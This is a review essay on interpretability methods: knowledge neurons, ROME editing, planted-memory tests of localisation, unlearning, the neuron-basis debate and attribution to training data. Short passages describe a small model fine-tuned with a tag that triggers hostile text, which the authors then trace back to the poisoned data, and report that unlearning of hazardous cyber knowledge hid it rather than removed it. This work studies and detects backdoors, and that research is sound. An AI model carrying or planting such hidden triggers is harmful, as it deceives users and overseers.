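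To see why the distinction matters, suppose neuron A adds 3 to the logit difference in each of two models. In the first, a backup neuron adds 2 only when A is removed, and the rest of the model adds 1. In the second, a counterweight subtracts 2 only while A is active, and the rest of the model adds 3.

| Compensating neuron | Intact model | Without A | Without the compensating neuron | Without both |
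|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Counterweight | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

In both models, ablating A lowers the logit difference by 1, a third of what A adds. To tell the models apart, we also have to ablate the compensating neuron in the intact model. This leaves the logit difference unchanged if the neuron is a backup, but raises it to 6 if the neuron is a counterweight.

The two cases also affect tests of whole circuits differently. If a circuit includes A but not its backup, the backup preserves much of the behaviour when the circuit is removed, so the circuit fails the comprehensiveness test. If a circuit includes A but not its counterweight, keeping only the circuit can push the logit difference above the full model's. This may be one reason some circuits recover more than 100 percent of the full model's logit difference.

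Restoring components one at a time to a model in which everything else has counterfactual activations would reveal a backup, but it misses components that work only in combination, which seem to be common. On the benchmark, ranking heads and blocks by single restorations gave an average CPR of 0.28, no better than random, while ranking them by single ablations gave 1.14. A more promising way to find backups is to ablate the top-ranked set first and then look for components whose ablation has a larger effect than before.

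## Do top-ranked neurons hold the knowledge credited to them?

Suppose one neuron ranks first for the answer "Warsaw" to our query about Poland's capital. A reader could take its high score to mean that the neuron matters for this output, that the model stores the fact there, or that the neuron stands for a single concept. Each claim can be true without the others, as three hypothetical neurons show.

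| What the neuron does | Matters for "Warsaw"? | Stores the fact? | One concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the names of all capital cities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", and also responds to chess openings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", as does a second neuron | Not if we remove it alone | Yes | Yes |

Ablation tests the first claim, either for single neurons or for groups such as the 200 or so that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. Storage is a claim about weights, since activations disappear once the model has answered. We can test it by finding which weights training changed, or by showing that changing certain weights changes the fact wherever the model uses it. A score for one query can't show whether a neuron stands for one concept, because it comes from a single text and we need to see what the neuron does across many.

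### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues introduced knowledge neurons and claimed that they store facts. According to *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the claim is that a fact is stored in two to five MLP neurons, usually in the top layers. When Dai and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell while the probabilities of other tokens hardly changed.

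The number of neurons found is small partly because of the search procedure. The version that Niu and colleagues ran scores neurons with integrated gradients and keeps those that reach 20 percent of the highest score on at least 70 percent of the prompts for a fact. It then raises or lowers the 70 percent threshold in steps of five points until between two and five neurons are left. The search could therefore return five neurons for a fact that is spread over 500.

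Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, using BERT and sentences in which "this" or "that" goes with a singular noun and "these" or "those" with a plural one. They found one neuron for singular and one for plural. The search identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93 percent of the combinations with "this" and 75 percent of the combinations with "that". Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". But it lowered the probability of "scattered" too, which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

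Suppressing the neurons changed probabilities but rarely the model's choice. Across four sets of sentences, it reduced the share on which BERT preferred the right word by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 2 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

These results count against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact by themselves. They don't rule out that the neurons hold part of it, because other neurons may be enough to preserve the answer.

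### Tracing a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues argued for a different location, with MLPs in the middle layers recalling the fact and attention near the top copying it to the output. They based this on a method they called causal tracing, which adds random noise to the vectors of the words that name the subject in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". The method then restores one hidden state at a time and tests whether the right answer returns.

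Causal tracing is a test of the first claim, since it shows which activations carry information that the answer depends on. To support the claim about storage, Meng and colleagues also edited the weights, with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). Let W be the matrix that projects an MLP's hidden layer back down, k the hidden-layer vector that the subject produces, and v an output that would lead to the new answer. The simplest edit of this kind is

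W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix turns k into v and gives the same output as before for any input at right angles to k. If an input has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it, its output changes by 30 percent as much as the output for k. ROME uses a more refined formula, but the effect of its edits on another prompt also depends on how closely that prompt's vector resembles k.

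ROME edits usually produce the intended answer. Niu and colleagues measured success rates of 96 to 100 percent on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. But the edits often didn't carry over to other ways of expressing the same fact. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

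Niu and colleagues take such failures as evidence that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. I would conclude only that editing one place doesn't change everything the model has learned about a fact. The model could store the link from Canada to its capital in a different place from the link back, in which case the edit changed only one of them.

Niu and colleagues also repeated the tracing. They could no longer distinguish an early site from a late one for grammatical agreement or for many facts.

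According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the success of an edit was unrelated to where tracing had located the fact. This can happen because an edit to one layer can override the effect of another. Suppose that layer 15 alone favours "Warsaw" over "Kraków", by a logit difference of 3. Tracing will point to layer 15, but an edit to layer 20 that subtracts 6 from that difference will also make the model answer "Kraków". The weights in layer 15 are unchanged, so undoing the edit would bring "Warsaw" back. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited location can control the answer, but not that the model stored the fact there.

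### Planting a memory in chosen weights

If researchers choose which neurons store a memory, they can check directly whether a method finds those neurons. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked 1 percent of a model's neurons at random and fine-tuned only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used five methods to rank the neurons by importance to the sentence and took the top 1 percent in each layer. The table shows the share of the fine-tuned neurons that each method found.

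| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, pushed towards 0 or 1 (Hard Concrete) | 50% | 30% | 34% | 37% |
| Learned mask with a penalty on its size (Slimming) | 48% | 19% | 37% | 40% |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 25% | 4% | 11% | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Activation size times length of output vector | 3% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
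| Random choice | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

All the methods beat chance, and the learned masks did best by a wide margin. Removing one neuron at a time measures each neuron's effect exactly, but it missed three-quarters of the planted neurons in GPT-2 small and nearly all of them in GPT-2 XL. One likely reason is that each planted neuron holds only a small part of the sentence, so removing it has little effect, while removing neurons that handle ordinary grammar can have a larger one. When Chang, Thomason and Jia planted each sentence in just 0.1 percent of the neurons, single removals found 54 percent of them in GPT-2 small, almost as many as the masks did. In GPT-2 XL, single removals found only 14 percent, compared with 35 to 48 percent for the masks.

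A perfect score may not be possible, because the answer key includes every neuron that was free to change, even those that fine-tuning hardly changed. Restricting a memory to randomly chosen neurons also differs from ordinary training, which can store it anywhere in the model.

For this reason, Chang, Thomason and Jia ran a second test on text that models had memorised during pretraining, including 505 passages for each Pythia model. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage, and it had to produce the next 48. They then switched off the neurons a method had picked for one passage and checked whether the model forgot that passage but still remembered the others. Removing 0.5 percent of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, chosen with Hard Concrete, made it forget 57.7 percent of the target passage's tokens on average. The five methods ranked in the same order as in the first test.

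But with every method, removing the chosen neurons also damaged other memorised passages, so the neurons mattered for the target passage but were not specific to it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, that a memorised paragraph has no single location, depends on many triggers in the text, and is entangled with the model's general language ability.

Removing neurons is a stricter test of where knowledge is stored than editing them, as Chang, Thomason and Jia point out. Switching neurons off gives a researcher little freedom to change the output, whereas gradient-based editing can succeed even on neurons that don't hold the knowledge.

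### A larger test in 2026

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information about 1,200 invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the weights they were willing to change. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. They then applied unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget, to three of the groups and checked which weights changed.

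The measure is roughly the probability that a method changed a randomly chosen planted weight more than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best of three existing methods, scored 0.515, while a simple method given the true locations scored 0.915. Judged by the model's answers alone, the two methods removed the addresses almost equally well.

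The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on data about other people. Many addresses came back after unlearning with AlphaEdit and MemFlex. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, relies on causal tracing to choose layers, while MemFlex selects parts of the model by their gradients. Fewer addresses came back after SimNPO, and the fewest came back when the method was given the locations. For phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as the method given the locations.

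This study extends the argument about editing from single facts to larger sets of personal data, though it evaluates changes to weights, not neuron rankings. It doesn't show whether a learned mask would have found the planted weights. AlphaEdit also relies on a theory of where models store facts during ordinary training, so memories scattered at random are an unfavourable test for it. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in well-defined places.

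They do give a good reason for planting memories anyway: without known locations, we could only check one attribution method against another.

Unlearning may also leave knowledge in place in models without planted memories. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models after unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

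### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Researchers have a separate dispute about whether a neuron stands for one concept, and for several years most thought it usually didn't. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

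The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own pattern of activation:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each pattern has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the other two, so later layers can detect which concept is present. The patterns cancel out if all three concepts occur together, but this does little harm if it rarely happens. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the three patterns as separate features, which is why researchers began to study such features instead of neurons.

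Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two concepts, with the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### The case for neurons in 2026

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata had helped to find some of that evidence. Changing Inception v1's architecture, but not its size or training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

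For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

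The gap between these figures depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the share varies with the cutoff for weak activations and with how broadly one defines a concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, and the neuron's history supports that reading, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. If the two poles were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

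Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic.

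Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions could predict its behaviour. A judge model using the descriptions distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a vague description may be enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

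They found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A full account of one prediction could therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to describe. These counts don't test the 90 percent estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

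In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which uses derivatives averaged over many token positions to identify the concepts that a vector inside the model represents. These readings are approximate, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy gradients at some positions distort the average. Shone and Dunlap therefore also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

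In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 2760 of layer 28 adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron cover unrelated subjects, but its output has one meaning. Shone and Dunlap's figure covers only what a neuron does "at once", so it is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It doesn't confirm Cammarata's estimate, which is about how many functions a pole has across different texts.

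Shone and Dunlap also examined facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, compared with two to five in the original account of knowledge neurons. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, but this doesn't show where the fact is stored. For example, the output vector of the "John" neuron contains nothing specific to the Gospel. The neuron's connection to the Gospel depends on what activates it on that question, which includes its own input weights and the earlier neurons and attention heads that supply its input.

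## Can attributions to training examples and to neurons be compared with each other?

Rank correlation and top-k overlap need lists with items in common, but training data attribution ranks documents and neuron attribution ranks neurons. If one method puts a travel page about Warsaw first and another puts neuron 8079 of layer 23 first, we can't tell from the lists whether the methods agree.

The two kinds of method do share techniques. Zhang and colleagues sort methods by technique and find counterparts for most of them:

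| Technique | Training examples | Neurons and other components |
|---|---|---|
| Changing units directly | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley value | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Plain gradients | Gradient dot product | Attribution patching |
| Hessian | Influence functions | None listed |
| Learned masks | None listed | Subnetwork pruning |
| Fitting a linear model | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

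But a document and a neuron that both have a Shapley value of 0.5 aren't directly comparable, even though the formula is the same. The document's value is calculated across many training runs, while the neuron's is calculated by running one finished model with different neurons switched off. To compare the two, researchers have either converted attributions of one kind into the other or used training data attribution to trace part of the model's interior back to training examples.

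### Converting one list into the other

In 2024, Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein proposed one method for converting attributions to training examples into attributions to neurons, and another for the reverse. The first, IA-Neurons, takes the r most influential training examples for a query, runs neuron attribution on each, and lists each example's top neuron, so the same neuron can appear more than once. These neurons matter for the model's predictions on the training examples, but they may not matter for its prediction on the query.

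NA-Instances turns neurons into documents by ranking training examples according to the important neurons they share with the query:

score = sum over shared neurons of (2ˢ − 1) / log₂(m + 1)

Here s is the neuron's score on the training example, and m is the neuron's rank on that example's list. Suppose the query's important neurons are A, B and C.

| Rank on the example's list | Neuron | Score on the example | On the query's list? | Contribution |
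|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | Yes | 0.741 |
| 2 | D | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.3 | Yes | 0.116 |

The total is 0.857. The calculation doesn't use the query's own neuron scores or the order of its list, so the example would get 0.857 whether neuron A accounted for nearly all of the query's answer or scored just high enough to be listed.

Yu and colleagues adapted the formula from discounted cumulative gain, a measure of how well a search engine orders its results. Search results often have whole-number grades, and the exponential 2ˢ − 1 makes a grade of 3 count seven times as much as a grade of 1. Neuron scores are changes in a probability, so they are usually well below 1, where 2ˢ − 1 is nearly proportional to s and the exponential makes little difference.

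NA-Instances doesn't estimate a counterfactual. Like hidden-state similarity, it can give a high score to a text that the model never saw in training.

### What the ablation tests found

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m to check claims against evidence (AVeriTeC), decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and answer multiple-choice commonsense questions (CoS-QA). They scored neurons with integrated gradients, and training examples with influence functions and gradient dot products. For the training examples, they took gradients only for the classification layer they had added on top of each model, so these scores didn't directly measure how an example had changed any neuron's weights.

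In their sufficiency test, they kept one MLP neuron active and set the others to zero. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed the same, first with a random neuron active and then with the top-ranked one.

| Model | AVeriTeC | MNLI | CoS-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 87.0, 88.0 | 88.8, 88.8 | 81.9, 81.9 |
| Pythia-410m | 77.8, 77.6 | 86.2, 86.2 | 65.3, 65.3 |
| BLOOM-560m | 69.8, 70.6 | 82.3, 82.4 | 75.9, 76.0 |

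Yu and colleagues write that models perform "astonishingly well" with only their most important neuron. But the models did just as well with a random neuron, so their performance can't be credited to the choice of neuron. OPT-125m has about 37,000 MLP neurons, and keeping one is almost the same as keeping none, so the test removes too many neurons to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the percentages are high because the attention layers, which they left intact, preserve the answers. The ablated models can't have just repeated one label on MNLI. Its three labels are about equally common and the intact models were right 63 to 72 percent of the time, so a constant answer could have matched at most about 70 percent of the intact models' predictions.

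Their comprehensiveness test switched off 100 neurons. Here a lower percentage of unchanged answers is better.

| Model | How the 100 neurons were chosen | AVeriTeC | MNLI | CoS-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | At random | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| | Integrated gradients | 68 | 95 | 100 |
| | IA-Neurons, influence functions | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| | IA-Neurons, gradient dot products | 96 | 100 | 100 |
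| BLOOM-560m | At random | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| | Integrated gradients | 69 | 95 | 100 |
| | IA-Neurons, influence functions | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| | IA-Neurons, gradient dot products | 89 | 99 | 100 |

Switching off neurons chosen by integrated gradients changed almost a third of the answers on AVeriTeC, 5 percent on MNLI and almost none on CoS-QA. In Pythia-410m, switching off a set of neurons never changed more than 0.4 percent of the answers on any task.

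The paper's text understates these differences. It calls the gaps between IA-Neurons and random neurons marginal, at less than one point, but for BLOOM on AVeriTeC they are 4.6 points with influence functions and 11 points with gradient dot products. It also describes integrated gradients as only slightly better than IA-Neurons, but the table above shows gaps of 20 to 31 points on AVeriTeC.

IA-Neurons may also have been at a disadvantage. If many of the 100 influential examples have the same top neuron, the list contains far fewer than 100 different neurons to switch off.

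### Training examples, overlap and shortcuts

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the top-ranked training examples. Random examples produced better models than the examples the influence methods ranked highest. On MNLI, even the examples NA-Instances ranked lowest generally produced better models than random examples did.

They attribute this to the variety of examples in each set. With OPT-125m on MNLI, accuracy was about 0.55 for the random set and the lowest-ranked NA-Instances set, and less than 0.40 for the others. Those two sets were also the most varied, with an average similarity between examples of 0.49 and 0.45, compared with 0.56 to 0.64 for the rest. The test therefore measures how useful a set is for training a model on the whole task, and ten nearly identical documents could do poorly on it even if they were the true source of one answer.

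In some settings, the influence methods kept selecting the same few training examples. For BLOOM on MNLI, the ten most influential examples for every test query came from the same 30 training examples, compared with 1,776 for NA-Instances. But on CoS-QA, influence functions selected 2,017 different examples for OPT, while NA-Instances selected 325. Neither influence method normalised its gradients, so the small pools may be due more to the problem that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found with large gradients than to a general weakness of training data attribution.

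Influence functions and gradient dot products shared more than 80 percent of their top examples. Each shared less than 20 percent with NA-Instances when the lists contained the top tenth of the training data. Two random lists of that size would share 10 percent, so the agreement with NA-Instances is weak at best.

Integrated gradients found most of the neurons that IA-Neurons found, and many others. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that neuron attribution reveals more, but the result is partly due to the procedure, because IA-Neurons uses integrated gradients to choose its neurons and takes only one per influential example. If all the queries draw on the same 30 examples, it can't find more than 30 different neurons.

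In the last experiment, Yu and colleagues looked for a shortcut that models learn from MNLI, that of assuming one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. They took test questions from HANS, a dataset designed to expose this shortcut, and kept those on which the models had wrongly answered that the second sentence follows. They then measured the word overlap between the two sentences in each top-ranked training example. If the shortcut caused the errors, a good method should return examples with high overlap.

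| Model and examples | NA-Instances | Gradient dot product | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, top 1 | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| OPT, top 10 | 0.161 | 0.214 | 0.162 |
| Pythia, top 1 | 0.196 | 0.213 | 0.162 |
| Pythia, top 10 | 0.231 | 0.171 | 0.161 |
| BLOOM, top 1 | 0.166 | 0.130 | 0.163 |
| BLOOM, top 10 | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.162 |

The paper concludes that NA-Instances is generally better at finding such shortcuts. It beat gradient dot products in four of the six rows, but in four rows it was within 0.005 of random selection. It had a clear advantage only for Pythia's top ten.

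The experiments still support several narrower conclusions. Integrated gradients found neurons that two of the models relied on for AVeriTeC, the models preserved most of their answers with almost no MLP neurons, and NA-Instances chose mostly different examples from the influence methods. The experiments don't establish the broader claim that neuron attribution reveals more of a model's knowledge, because the ablation tests evaluated influence methods using neurons that those methods never ranked, and the fine-tuning test favoured varied training sets.

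### Making an internal direction the target

Training data attribution doesn't have to explain an output. Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, targets a direction inside the model instead. Let a be a layer's activation vector on a query, and let v be the direction for a trait such as malice. The score of a training example z is

s(z) = −∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that training on z strengthens the direction. If v selected one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer, the same formula would rank documents by their influence on one neuron. Kowal and colleagues instead used directions that combine many coordinates, along with features from sparse autoencoders.

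They also derived two faster methods by simplifying the formula. They first replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix, then assumed that a training step moves the activations on the query the same way it moves those on the training example. This leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Projection Difference approximates that gradient by comparing the activations on the training answer with those on the model's own answer. Vector Filter uses only the activations on the training answer.

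| Method | What it multiplies by v | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect of training on the query's activations | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Activations on the training answer minus those on the model's answer | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activations on the training answer | 57 |

The time for Concept Influence leaves out the calculation of the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

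In the experiments that removed examples and retrained the model, the faster methods did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. On a dataset of faulty mathematics, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the examples that made the model malicious. When the trait was flattery, Projection Difference did best on two of the four datasets.

Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for malicious answers from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, 67, and a malicious-answer score of 0.8, the best result of any method tested. The result is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it is weak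 evidence about causes, because Vector Filter measures how strongly a text resembles the trait and doesn't estimate the effect of training on it.

Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients and the same Hessian approximation, but Concept Influence measures changes in an activation, while ordinary influence functions measure changes in a loss. On three of the four datasets, their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. For a malicious answer about revenge, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the autoencoder features they activated. The groups with the most influence on the answer's loss concerned topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while those with the most influence on the malicious direction concerned conspiracy theories and crime. Because the two scores measure different quantities, it means little that the top group for the direction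 scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top group for the loss.

Tracing an internal target to training examples can also reveal the source of behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model to print hostile text whenever a certain tag appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, without using the tag or the hostile text, and picked out the new ones. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on these features. The ranking identified the hostile examples with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A method that starts from an output would have required someone to see the hostile text first.

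### Tracing units to the data that formed them

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply the same idea to single units, such as neurons and attention heads. They choose a target f that measures how well the unit does its job, and use only the unit's own weights U:

s(z) = −∇f(U)ᵀ H(U)⁻¹ ∇L(z; U)

For example, let a neuron's activation be max(0, w · x), where x is its input and w its input weights, and replace the Hessian with the identity. The target is the neuron's activation on the query, where x = (1, 0) and the neuron is active. A training example with x = (2, 1) also activates the neuron, and its loss would fall by 0.5 per unit of extra activation. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −0.5 × (2, 1) = (−1, −0.5), and the gradient of the target is (1, 0). The score is minus their dot product, which is 1. If the training example didn't activate the neuron,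 it would score 0.

Chen and colleagues describe a method for MLP neurons that uses the activation as the target and includes both the input and output weights. But a neuron's output weights have no effect on its own activation, so they add nothing to the score. The method can find documents that influenced when the neuron activates, but not those that influenced what it adds to the residual stream. Finding documents of the second kind would require a different target, such as the neuron's direct contribution to a logit.

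In their retraining experiments, Chen and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads, not neurons. An induction head continues a repeated pattern: if "A B" occurred earlier in the text, it raises the probability of B after the next A. They trained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored every training sample from the period in which these heads form. Ignoring the highest-scoring tenth or so of the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Random samples had almost no effect. The chosen samples also had a larger effect than random ones matched for repeated word sequences, domain and other properties.

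The top samples were full of repetition, including XML, LaTeX and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". But the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without these samples, and still developed to some extent when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the samples during the critical period. The high-scoring samples therefore affected how quickly the heads formed, but the model could learn the same ability from many other texts.

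Researchers can also use this method to compare two units directly, because it gives each unit its own list of documents. In the smallest model, the top samples for three induction heads overlapped heavily with one another but much less with those for three other heads.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, work in the opposite direction, from a desired change inside the model to the data that should produce it. Their method is closely related to the Bayesian influence function. They vary the parameters of one attention head near their trained values and measure how the overall loss changes together with the loss on each training token. This gives a matrix χ with a row for each head and a column for each token. If dh is a small change in the weights given to the tokens, the predicted change in the heads is

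dμ = χ dh

Inverting this relation gives the smallest reweighting that should produce a chosen change. Wang and Murfet tested this on a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. The matrix linked the induction heads to tokens that continue a repeated pattern. When they gave those tokens a weight of zero in training, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of four, the heads formed sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

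They also used training data to influence which of two algorithms small transformers learned. The task was to recognise correctly nested brackets, but the training data left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. On the omitted sequences, 100 models had an average accuracy of 31 percent, and most had learned to count. Adding training sequences that were nested except for two extra closing brackets lowered the average to 0.4 percent, so every model counted. Adding sequences with almost equal counts raised it to 50 percent.

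The second intervention worked for a different reason from the one Wang and Murfet had planned. They meant to make the counting solution more complex by their measure, but the new data made both solutions simpler, especially the nesting one. The experiment shows that data can change which algorithm a model learns, but it only partly confirms their explanation of how it does so.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace data to a simplified description of a model's behaviour. They used 75 sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.2 3B to predict how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't". Let X hold the features' activations on many prompts and Y the log-probabilities of refusal. The fitted weights are

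W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

They then took one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and estimated the change in W. An example can change W by altering the features' activations or the refusals themselves. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, but also between refusal and questions about religious and ethnic groups.

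These scores explain the fitted description, which captures only part of the model's behaviour. The description predicted whether the model would refuse with 64 to 70 percent accuracy, between 2 and 14 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. After human review, Habibi and colleagues also removed examples whose main effects seemed unintended and fine-tuned again. Accuracy rose from 79.5 percent with all 200 examples to 84 percent, but the model had scored 85 percent before any fine-tuning. They did not test removing an equal number of random examples, so the gain may come from using fewer examples or a different mix.

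### Testing documents and neurons together

A score with an internal target gives a prediction that we can test by retraining, whereas comparing two converted lists cannot show that either list is wrong. Suppose neuron attribution picks out a neuron for the answer "Warsaw". We could rank the training documents by their influence on that neuron, retrain without the top documents, and measure both the neuron's effect and the answer.

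| Neuron's effect | Probability of "Warsaw" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The documents shaped the neuron and the answer, perhaps separately |
| Falls | Stays the same | Other parts of the model can produce the answer |
| Stays the same | Falls | The documents affected the answer through other parts |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Other documents were enough |

The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit the first row, with induction heads in place of the neuron. When they ignored the top samples, the heads weakened and the models became worse at using earlier text to predict later text. They regard this as causal evidence that induction heads support this ability, but acknowledge that hidden common causes are possible. For example, repetitive text could train the heads and, separately, other parts of the model that use earlier text.

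Ablation could help separate these explanations. If the documents affected the ability only through the heads, switching off the heads in both the original and the retrained model should remove the difference in ability between the two models. Any remaining difference would have to come from somewhere else.

Such tests also require the unit to keep its role after retraining. With a new random seed, the neuron at the same position may do something unrelated. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues kept the seed and data order fixed, but some induction heads in their 160-million-parameter model still weakened while others grew stronger. A researcher who tracked only one of the weakened heads would have overestimated how much the mechanism as a whole had weakened.
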